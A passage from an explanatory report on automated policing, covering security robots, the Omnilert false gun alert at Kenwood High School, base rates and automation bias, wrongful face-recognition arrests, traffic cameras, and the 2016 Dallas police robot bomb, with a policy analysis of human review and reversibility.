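Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that investigates the social effects of AI, counted at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Its reporters searched news articles and contacted contract holders, and it published the count with 404 Media in the summer of 2026. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations. NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) covered the findings that August.

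The count leaves out many robots, so 13 in 21 should not be read as a failure rate. Knightscope alone had 52 machines with 23 clients at the end of 2020, and one casino operator later had them at ten properties. News searches tend to find public bodies, which announce their robots and then have to explain cancelling them, and to miss clients such as a hospital that renews its lease without publicity. But some clients did not reply, so more of the 21 may have ended than the reporters could confirm.

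Programmes also end for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance. Hayward, which spent over $137,000 in two years, blamed the cost of the pandemic, and Salem said it had no further funding. The New York police returned a Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry over surveillance.

Some customers keep renewing their contracts. BriefGlance's *Knightscope Secures $2M in Contracts, Expanding Autonomous Security Footprint* lists 21 robot renewals and 20 new robots, and mentions a health system in its ninth year as a client. Huntington Park signed up for a sixth year despite the incident with the button. These renewals are evidence that customers find the robots worth paying for, if only as a visible sign that somebody is doing something, which law professor Andrew Ferguson calls "security theater".

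The high cost of guards makes patrol robots appealing. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* puts the cost of a round-the-clock guard post at $220,000 to $570,000 a year, because each post takes four shifts of people. Dublin's robots cost about $64,000 each. However, a robot saves money only if it replaces a guard, and Knightscope has recently been buying companies that employ human guards.

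In February 2026 Knightscope acquired Event Risk, a security firm, and gained a workforce of more than 400. It had lost $33.8 million the year before on revenue of $11.3 million (Knightscope, 2026). Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than three times that of a year earlier, and it credited the guard business for the growth. Li declined to discuss the cancelled programmes with Proof News. "Technology cannot do everything — and neither can people," he wrote, but he thought the combination could be very powerful. The company still planned to begin deploying a new robot, the K7, in the last quarter of the year.

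Daxbot has moved further from policing. In Tempe, Arizona, one of its robots became briefly famous after a video showed a passer-by outwitting it as it demanded that he "leave the premises". He later noticed that the robots had stopped shouting at him and would only pause, then roll slowly on, before they disappeared altogether. Since September 2025, at least nine cities have hired the company to check whether pavements meet disability-access rules, work that gives nobody a motive to fool the robot.

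### Raleigh's driverless patrol cars

The mixed record has not deterred other cities. In October, Wardwell and Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* that the police chief of Raleigh, North Carolina, had proposed driverless patrol cars. The cars would follow preset routes downtown and stream live video to the department's crime centre.

This is the K5's job at a car's size and speed. A 4,000-pound car at 25 miles an hour has more than 600 times the kinetic energy of a K5 at full speed, so a collision like the one with the toddler could easily kill. Li has called it "an idiotic assignment" to put a driverless vehicle of that weight on public roads and expect it never to kill anyone. But he sells a slower competitor, and driverless taxis have given the industry far more practice in traffic than any patrol robot has had. The driving may be the easier part of the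 proposal to justify. Raleigh would still need to show that a moving camera improves public safety in a way that a fixed one does not.

### From unarmed robots to armed ones

A robot must reach the right place with its cameras, microphones and radio link working before it can judge a threat, and the K5 in San Antonio could not do this reliably. Similar faults in an armed robot would be dangerous even if a careful operator had to approve every shot, because the operator would be deciding from bad video.

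The K5's record is much weaker evidence about the judgement that ED-209 got wrong. No K5 has to decide whether a man has dropped his gun, so nobody can estimate from its history how often it would get this wrong. Knightscope reports more than 4.4 million hours of autonomous operation, which are useful evidence about collisions but include few confrontations and no decisions to shoot. A perfect patrol record would not qualify a robot to carry a weapon, and a better-built machine with newer software might still succeed even if earlier robots had patrolled poorly.

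Arming a patrol robot would also make false alarms more serious relative to missed threats. Most of the K5's known failures are failures to do something useful. A designer can reduce missed threats by making the detector react to weaker signs, but this usually causes more false alarms. A false alarm can kill someone if the robot can fire, whereas it may only send a guard across a car park if the robot just sends alerts.

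The way cities bought and introduced these robots would carry over most directly to armed ones. Huntington Park put a machine marked "POLICE" among families before connecting its emergency button, and it awarded the contract without competitive bidding. Neither decision was related to the quality of the software. A department that introduced an armed robot as casually could get someone killed even if the machine worked as designed.

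An unarmed robot can still bring force to a scene by calling people who are armed. Guariglia (2021), in *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity, They’re a Privacy Disaster*, objects to robots that label someone suspicious and alert the police, because a call to the police "can prove equally deadly". Knightscope can now supply both the robot and the armed guard. Its robots remain unarmed, but its *Request Briefing* page has a picture of a human "armed security agent on patrol".

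## Software that triggers stops, arrests and fines

Software can send armed officers to someone without any robot at the scene. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and his friends waited for a ride home from football practice. A program that analyses the school's camera footage flagged the object in his hand as a possible gun. Nineteen minutes later, police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him.

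The program made a mistaken judgement, as ED-209 did, but it could not hurt anyone by itself. People applied the force, and each person in the chain had a chance to stop the error.

### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, makes the program, Gun Detect. As Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?*, the program searches camera footage for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely a threat is. If the estimate passes a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the alert before sending it to the school.

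Under the procedure set out in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department then review each alert again and either validate or cancel it. They notify the police only if they validate it. Principals also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed.

On paper, then, this was a human-in-the-loop system with two layers of review. The district's timeline shows how the police came anyway:

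- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two district safety officials and a police representative reviewed it and cancelled it.
- 7:17: The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

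Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner reported the findings that November. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text, which a user zooming in on a phone could easily overlook. The principal tried to reach the district's safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

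ED-209 kept counting because it did not detect that Kinney had dropped the gun. At Kenwood, 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, three people had already recognized that there was no gun. But the alarm and its cancellation were sent separately, so the alarm could be passed on without the cancellation. By the time the alarm reached the officers, it also no longer included the information that software had made the identification and that people had looked at the picture and rejected it.

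The district responded mainly with retraining. That may help, but the inspector general could not confirm that the original training took place as described, because nobody produced attendance logs. The inspector general also recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the investigators also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

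That last problem is the most serious because it means the system had no working emergency stop. *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system. It also recommends that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. These changes would protect people even when a principal misses a text.

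#### What the software got wrong

Accounts of the error differ slightly. A company spokesperson blamed the way the crisp packet was lit and other problems with the image. The inspector general said the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket. Police showed Allen the picture, and he did not think it looked like a gun.

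Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, because the software analyses moving objects and does not consider race or gender. But a program that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for instance if its cameras handle dark skin badly in poor light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which cannot be determined by studying the software.

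The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had worked as designed. Both statements are defensible if the program's only job is to show people pictures that might contain a gun. But the arrangement as a whole was supposed to keep armed police away from an unarmed boy with a snack, and it failed to do so.

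#### The lawsuits

In November 2026, Allen and three other students, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They allege unlawful stops and searches, negligence and false imprisonment. According to the suit, officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, although the principal's letter after the incident had mentioned a search of one student, with the others as witnesses. The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using the system until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations.

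Omnilert also faces a suit for allegedly failing to detect a real gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. A student injured in the attack alleges that Omnilert's system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the system. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case.

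A more sensitive detector might catch a gun like the one in Nashville, at the price of more alarms like the one at Kenwood.

### Why most gun alarms are false

The base rate is how common a system's target is among everything it examines. Guns in schools are extremely rare compared with phones, umbrellas and snacks, so most alarms can be false even if the detector is excellent.

Suppose that a "pass" is one person walking past one camera, and that one pass in 10 million involves a real gun. The detector catches 99% of guns and raises a false alarm on one innocent pass in 100,000. Over 10 million passes:

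- The single gun produces 0.99 true alarms on average.
- The other 9,999,999 passes produce about 100 false alarms.
- The probability that an alarm is right is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100), or about 1%.

The maker of this detector could truthfully advertise that it catches 99% of guns, even though 99% of its alarms are false.

Even if the detector caught every gun, only about 1% of its alarms would be right. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise that to about 9%. How common guns are at the location matters even more. If the same detector worked somewhere that one pass in 1,000 involved a gun, 99% of its alarms would be right. Good test results on a film set where many actors carry pistols would therefore be a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm at a school.

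A school district can reach 10 million passes quickly. Baltimore County spends $560,000 a year on the monitoring service, or about $5.09 per student, which works out to roughly 110,000 students. If each walked past a camera ten times a day, the district would reach 10 million passes in about nine school days.

Human review can make alarms much more reliable. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects its software first flagged. If reviewers in the example removed 96% of the false alarms and kept every real gun, about 20% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A second review could raise that share further if the second reviewer didn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

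#### The figures from Baltimore County

The students allege in their suit that more than 99% of the alerts in the district were false. The inspector general made a narrower finding, that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. Matthews points out that the other alerts were not all mistakes about guns, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, the percentages of alerts passed on at each stage imply that out of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

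According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the alert reported a 90% probability of a gun. A score from an image classifier often reflects mainly how closely a picture resembles its training examples, though anyone reading the alert would naturally think there were nine chances in ten that a student was armed. The score is a real probability only if the developer has adjusted it for how rare guns are at the place in question and checked that alerts scored at 90% turn out to be guns nine times in ten. The inspector general's figure covers alerts with every score, so it can't prove that this score was misleading, but it is a strong reason to doubt it.

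A detector can be useful even if 99% of its alarms are false. In the worked example, a gun is about 100,000 times more likely when the alarm sounds than on an ordinary pass. That easily justifies having someone check the video immediately, which took two minutes at Kenwood, but not pointing guns at a teenager before anyone has checked it.

### Automation bias

Human reviewers may leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected because of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: people miss things that the system fails to flag, and they act on its bad advice. Effort is part of the reason. In an experiment where 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels, participants corrected fewer mistakes if corrections took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

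*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on this problem, in which 135 people took part in a simulated drone war. Each participant saw eight aerial pictures in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its opinions were in fact random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

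The participants' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of those cases. The result was the same whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

This is alarming, but less foolish than it may seem, because the participants couldn't look at the symbol again and nobody told them how often the robot was right. If it had been as accurate as they were and had made its mistakes independently, either would have been equally likely to be right when they disagreed, and changing their answer about half the time would have been reasonable. Their mistake was to assume that the robot had any skill. They were also less willing to change their answer if they had first identified the target as civilian, so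 they still cared about whom they might kill.

Experts also follow bad advice from software. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that bad advice cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the evidence the whole time, unlike the people in the drone experiment.

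Other studies have found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judging tissue samples abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI's advice led them to correct their own mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public and measured automation bias at 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.

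Studies may disagree about automation bias partly because their participants differ. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The evidence for the bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks close to their real work.

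Kenwood fits this mixed picture. Omnilert's reviewers let a false alarm through, but the three officials who saw it next overruled the software almost at once. The principal may have trusted the software too much, or may not have known that anyone had overruled it. To measure automation bias, a police department would therefore have to slip known false alarms into its own reviewers' work and count how many they passed on. It can't use a figure from radiology or drone games.

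### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known people, such as holders of driving licences. The software scores each comparison for similarity and returns the closest faces. The base rate is a problem here too, because the database contains at most one culprit and may contain none. If the software wrongly matched only one stranger in a million, a search of 40 million photographs would still return about 40 innocent people who resembled the suspect.

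In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. They held him for about 30 hours. The police had run a poor-quality still from the shop's security video through face recognition, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Williams. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, the photo was only the ninth most likely match.

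A detective then put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor picked him out. The contractor had not seen the theft, only the same video. The identification added very little, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. A line-up works best when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to their appearance, because a witness's choice then adds new evidence. If software has chosen the suspect for looking like the man in the video, someone who compares him with the video will probably notice the resemblance too.

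Williams settled with the city in June 2024 for $300,000 and changes to police rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face-recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They must also have independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit the cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

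The rule about line-ups is the most valuable part, as the case of Trevis Williams, another Black man, shows. New York police arrested him in April 2025 after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. In August, the *New York Times* reported that face recognition had produced several candidates from grainy video, Williams among them, and that the woman had picked him from a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

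Unlike the witness in Detroit, this one had seen the offender herself, so her identification looked stronger. But the suspect in the line-up was a lookalike the software had picked. Police could have caught the mistake without understanding the algorithm, by comparing his height with her description or checking his phone.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was detained in 2025 after police in Fargo, North Dakota, linked her to bank fraud with the help of face recognition. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

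#### Can people correct the matches?

Police departments often say that a facial recognition match is only a lead and that a trained person makes the decision, but comparing strangers' faces is difficult. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that the average person gets 20% to 30% of answers wrong in standard tests of whether two photographs show the same stranger.

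Researchers showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, for two, five or ten seconds each, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered alone, saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system and then answered again. They were told, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its decisions made people more accurate on average, especially when they had only two seconds. But they still did worse than the system would have done alone, and their accuracy fell whenever it was wrong. They rejected some of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones, which made them an unreliable safeguard.

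The way software presents its answer also affects people's judgement. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed some people a similarity score and others only the system's verdict of match or no match. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict leaned towards answering "match" and were over-confident about difficult pairs of faces. An officer who receives one name with no score or list of alternatives may be in a similar position.

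Both experiments used pairs of photographs. Matches from a police search are probably harder to check, because the software has already picked the most similar faces out of millions. Asking a person to look at the faces again is therefore a weak safeguard, and it is much safer to have them find another kind of evidence, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or an alibi. Face recognition can be a useful source of leads if the police treat them only as leads, because a wrong name does an innocent person little harm when an officer rules it out before contacting them.

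### Traffic fines and the case for automation

Traffic cameras also make mistakes, and cities use them to issue enormous numbers of fines, yet they cause much less alarm. New York's buses carry cameras that record vehicles double-parking or blocking bus lanes and stops. Software from Hayden AI picks out apparent offences, and city staff review the evidence before the owner gets a ticket. Fines start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat offenders.

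In 2024 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the buses, acknowledged that the system had led to more than 3,800 mistaken tickets. Hundreds of them went to drivers who had parked legally. Human review had failed again, and far more often than at Kenwood. But the drivers received a letter instead of having a gun pointed at them. They had time to dispute the ticket and could get their money back once the city accepted that it was wrong.

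Automated enforcement also has advantages over the police officer it replaces. A camera applies the same speed limit to every driver, regardless of race, accent or rudeness. If a city collects a fine by post, the driver and an armed officer do not have to meet at the roadside, where either might panic or the officer might mistake a hand reaching for a licence for one reaching for a gun.

The evidence on safety is good too, at least for speed cameras. Wilson and colleagues examined 35 studies for a 2010 Cochrane review. There were fewer crashes near the cameras in every study that measured them, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and authorities tend to put cameras where there has recently been a run of bad crashes. Some of those places would have improved anyway, which could explain part of the fall but probably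 not all of it, because drivers near cameras also slowed down.

A camera treats everyone who passes it alike, but people decide which streets get cameras. *ProPublica* reported in 2022 that households in mostly Black and Hispanic parts of Chicago had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Software also repeats its mistakes, so one wrong parking rule can produce bad tickets from every camera-equipped bus on a route.

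### Reversibility as a test

The harm these systems cause depends partly on what happens before someone corrects a mistake, and some of that harm can't be undone. If a fine is wrong, the city can refund it, though the driver has still lost some time and temper. A court can order compensation for Angela Lipps but can't give her back the five months she lost. Allen went home the same evening, but a month later he was in therapy and avoiding the benches where the police had found him. If the police shoot someone by mistake, no later correction can undo the injury or death.

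This suggests that when a penalty is small, delayed and easy to cancel, a city can reasonably let software start the process and rely on appeals to catch many of the errors. When the harm is immediate and permanent, the checking has to happen first because an appeal would come too late. Face-recognition leads fall between the two. The Detroit settlement requires independent evidence before an arrest because an arrest is much harder to undo than adding a name to a list.

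Delay helps only if someone can use it to correct the error. The police reached Kenwood 17 minutes after the officials cancelled the alert, which was plenty of time to call them off, but the officers never learned of the cancellation. Appeals have a similar weakness, because they correct only the errors that people notice and have time to contest. A driver with two jobs may pay $50 for an offence that never happened. A city that measures its mistakes by counting successful appeals will therefore underestimate them. It would get a better estimate by checking a random sample of tickets, including paid ones.

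A small penalty can also lead to serious, sometimes irreversible harm. Drivers who ignore a ticket, or never receive it, build up debts, and the city may tow their cars or armed police may stop them. Ashtian Barnes, the driver in *Barnes v. Felix*, died in a stop for unpaid tolls.

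## The robot bomb in Dallas, 2016

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas. Early the next morning, police killed him by detonating about a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. US police had never before deliberately killed anyone with a robot.

The robot made no decisions. The police chief approved the plan, an officer steered the robot by remote control, and officers set off the charge. The law professor Elizabeth Joh wrote in *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks* that this "wasn't quite a 'Robocop' scenario". Because people made all the decisions, the case helps to isolate what changes when police can kill someone without going near them.

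### The ambush and the standoff

The shooting began at about 9 p.m., near the end of a march against the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling and Philando Castile. Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan, wanted revenge on the police. He killed Lorne Ahrens, Michael Krol, Patricio Zamarripa and Brent Thompson in the street, then got into El Centro College and shot Michael Smith from a second-floor window. He also wounded nine other officers and two civilians.

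Much of what the public knows about the standoff comes from WFAA (2021), a Dallas television station that spent years trying to get the police records. Body-camera video shows that Johnson opened fire when officers found him on the second floor. When they told him to drop his weapon and come out, he shouted "No surrender!" and fired again. He had taken cover around a corner off a narrow corridor, and his bullets passed easily through the plasterboard walls.

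Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to Johnson for about four hours from some 30 feet away. In Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026), Gordon recalls moving around as he spoke so that Johnson could not aim at his voice. Johnson talked freely once he accepted that Gordon was Black too, but he would not surrender. When Gordon offered to let him tell his story to television crews, he answered, "I've said enough with this rifle." Gordon concluded that Johnson had come there to die. Johnson also said he had planted bombs, though police later found none.

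### How the police chose a bomb

The police chief, David Brown, asked the SWAT team for a creative plan that would not put another officer in the line of fire. The team had one by the time he returned from briefing the public. According to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016), Brown said they had improvised it in 15 or 20 minutes.

Thompson (2020), in *Standoff*, a book about the attack, describes how the team got there. Together with WFAA's interviews, it gives their reasons for rejecting the alternatives:

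- Tear gas might have driven Johnson out shooting. Many officers did not have their gas masks with them, and he might have brought one.
- Firing a .50-calibre rifle through the walls would have meant guessing where he was, in a building full of police and perhaps students.
- A robot with a shotgun moved so slowly that he could probably have disabled it first.
- Officers who came through the ceiling or down the outside of the building would have been too exposed.
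- If they waited, he might charge at them down the corridor.

Jeremy Borchardt, the team's explosives specialist, preferred a bomb partly because it needed no precision and the robot only had to get close. The robot's limitations were therefore one reason the police used a more destructive weapon than a gun.

Borchardt's sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused. The team normally used grams of explosive, and a pound in a confined space could injure its own officers. If they moved back to avoid the blast, Johnson might escape and kill more people. Borchardt replied that they already had authority to use deadly force, and that department orders let them use any available weapon. Hertel then agreed, and Brown approved the plan. Brown's only guidance on the amount of explosive was "Don't bring the building down", according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016).

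Police told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone. Borchardt drove it down the corridor, with a library book steadying the explosive, and watched through its camera. Johnson crouched with his rifle raised and then almost lay down in front of it. Borchardt thought Johnson expected officers to attack from behind the robot. Borchardt pressed the detonator twice and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a colleague pressed the backup, and the bomb went off at about 2:30 a.m.

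Borchardt had good reason not to take Johnson's lying down as surrender, though it can be a sign of it, because Johnson still had his rifle up and had refused for hours to give in. A machine that judged only posture could not have told the difference. Borchardt could also have changed his mind until the last press of the button. *What's the Matter With "Bomb Robots"?*, a 2016 Verdict column by the law professor Michael Dorf, argues that this makes the robot less frightening than a bullet, which nobody can call back.

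The story about the phone is harder to defend as a general practice. The year before, police in San Jose, California, had used a robot to deliver a phone and a pizza to an armed man on a motorway overpass, and eventually talked him out of suicide. That works only if the person believes the robot is harmless, and after Dallas, someone in the same position has a reason to doubt it.

The plan also put bystanders at some risk. Two students hid in the building throughout the standoff and came out only on Friday morning. The team had rejected the rifle partly because a shot might hit someone like them. The bomb's effects were less likely than a stray heavy bullet to reach a distant room, but the officers did not know how much the corridor would amplify the blast.

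### Was the threat still imminent?

Brown defended the decision by saying that "other options would have exposed our officers to grave danger". This is a strong argument against sending officers down the corridor, but to justify attacking Johnson at all that night, the police also had to show that he was an immediate danger where he was.

Marjorie Cohn, a law professor, argued in Common Dreams (2016) that killing Johnson was unlawful and deprived him of due process, because he was isolated in a garage and threatened nobody at that moment. A Dallas defence lawyer quoted in Central Track's *A Bot Mess* thought the police had some obligation to wait him out. Dorf was less certain. He asked who had fired first, whether anyone was in the line of fire, and how patient police must be with a man who has already shot so many people. He thought that if the police could reasonably have shot Johnson,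 they could reasonably have blown him up, because the choice of weapon made no legal difference.

Cohn and Dorf both wrote within weeks of the attack and relied on early reports that placed the standoff in a garage. The mistake matters because a concrete garage might have given officers solid cover, whereas in the college they had plasterboard. The video released later shows Johnson firing at them repeatedly, which makes the police case considerably stronger than it looked in July 2016.

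It is unclear whether the police could have waited longer. By about 10 p.m. the team had Johnson more or less contained, and Thompson writes that the call was beginning to resemble the barricades it dealt with almost every week. Borchardt had urged his colleagues to move back behind the concrete-block walls of a stairwell, and had put another robot in the corridor as a sentry so they could watch from farther away. Johnson was wounded and might have weakened. But the sentry would have given them only an extra second or two of warning, and Johnson had already shot one officer from a window. The danger was real, but the police had a weaker case for claiming that time had run out.

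### Why the robot did not carry gas

Cohn also asked why, if police could attach explosives to a robot, they could not have attached tear gas. Police in Albuquerque, New Mexico, had done so in 2014, and an armed man barricaded in a motel room surrendered. According to The Intercept, police in Prince George's County, Maryland, had used a robot's water cannon in 1993 to disarm a man hiding in a closet.

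Charles Dunlap, a former military lawyer, had addressed this question a few days before Cohn's article, in Duke University's *Why didn’t the Dallas police use nonlethals against Micah Johnson?* (2016). He thought that rigging up a Taser that would reliably hit Johnson would have taken too long, and that a failed attempt would have used up the police's one chance to surprise him. Tear gas irritates people without necessarily incapacitating them, so a man who claimed to have planted bombs might still have been able to press a button. Stronger gases can kill, as they did in 2002 when Russian forces pumped a sedative into a Moscow theatre to end a siege and some 130 hostages died from it.

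These are good reasons for not improvising with gas that night. They do less to justify having no better option ready, because a department can fix the lack of gas masks and of a tested Taser mount before the next siege. US Justice Department guidance, which Dunlap quotes, permits deadly force only when other means "have failed or would be likely to fail". A badly equipped department will meet that condition more often, because its other means are more likely to fail. Dunlap wanted police to have more options, if only because a captured attacker may have useful information.

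### How distance changes the decision to kill

In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), Joh asks whether the law should still make allowances for officers' fear when a robot keeps them safe. Suppose a police robot detains a suspect, who starts shooting at it. A human officer in its place could usually shoot back. Joh argues that a robot the law treats as mere property should not be allowed to defend itself against a person at all. Joh also asks whether a machine that feels no fear or anger should have fewer excuses for using force than a human officer.

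When a robot keeps police out of danger, they don't need to kill to protect themselves, but they also have less reason to hesitate before using force. In KALW's *Bomb Robots*, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union said that the choice of weapon does not change the constitutional test, but that robots make deadly force easier to use and so encourage its overuse. Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, compares the robots to military drones. Commanders think carefully before sending pilots into danger, and presumably hesitate less when they can send a drone. If the same is true of police, robots will make force most tempting when officers are safe, which is when it is hardest to justify.

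Dorf doubted that distance makes people more willing to kill. Drone operators may see their targets as clearly as bomber pilots do, and many of the killers in the Rwandan genocide used machetes and clubs. This is a fair reply, but it does not answer Scherer's point about the risk to officers. A police chief who can end a siege without risking an officer has less reason to keep waiting, even with a clear view of the suspect on a screen.

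Scherer also saw that robots could have a benefit, by preventing some killings by frightened officers. Officers who believe they are in danger can panic and shoot someone needlessly, as he thought might have happened to Philando Castile. But robots could also lead impatient officers to kill people in other cases.

Whether panic or impatience is the greater danger probably depends on the kind of encounter. Panic is the greater danger at a traffic stop, but impatience is in a siege, where police often have hours and some cover. Police mostly send bomb-disposal robots to sieges, where an operator's calm helps least.

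Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was not especially troubled by Dallas, which he considered an extreme case with few good options. He thought there would be reason to worry if police began using robots routinely, for instance at traffic stops, or put less-lethal weapons on drones so that officers never had to approach anyone. Yet removing an officer's fear could save the most lives in these same encounters. Whether Calo's worry or Scherer's hope proved right would depend on how much more often police used force once it was safe for them.

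That question cannot be settled from the Dallas case, because the police were only partly at a distance. The robot meant that officers didn't have to walk towards Johnson's rifle, but they had spent hours within its range. A siege with every officer safely outside and no hostage inside would be a much clearer test, and the case for killing would be much weaker.

#### Joh's proposals

Joh expected police departments to adopt robots as they had adopted body cameras, using them first and writing the rules later. She calls for uniform national policies on how heavily police may arm robots and how much control people must keep. Until those exist, she would ban robots that can use a Taser or other weapon without a human decision. The federal government cannot dictate policy to local police, but it could refuse to fund robots for any department that enabled its robots to use deadly force without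 specific guidelines.

Joh doubted that a ban on lethal robots would last, for two reasons. The line between lethal and less-lethal weapons is blurred: at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents in which police used Tasers. And American police would probably demand armed robots as soon as criminals had them.

### The grand jury

On 31 January 2018, prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers who killed Johnson. The prosecutor noted in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* that a grand jury has to examine every police shooting, so the referral did not imply suspicion. According to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), the authorities had withheld ballistics reports and transcripts of the negotiations.

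The grand jury's decision protected these officers from prosecution, but because grand juries do not publish their reasoning, it gave other departments no rule about when they may use a robot to kill. It was clear who was responsible. "I approved it," Brown told CNN, in remarks reported by Time, and he said he would do it again. Scherer considered the legal position the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb by hand.

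### Did other police forces follow?

No second deliberate killing by a US police robot is on record, so the fear that Dallas would make such killings routine has not come true. Police had the equipment. The manufacturer Northrop Grumman said in 2015 that more than 1,100 of its Remotec robots were in use across the country, and that over 90% of police bomb squads had them. If killings like Johnson's had happened even once every two years on average, the chance of a ten-year gap would have been less than 1%.

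Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, recalled a "spray of doom" in the six months after Dallas. He then heard little about the tactic until San Francisco proposed a policy on it in 2022 (Har and Lauer, 2022, *Police can now legally use killer robots*). Lomax thought the danger to buildings and bystanders would deter many departments, especially in crowded cities. The circumstances in Dallas were also unusual because police knew roughly where Johnson was, had no doubt that he was a killer and had no hostages to protect.

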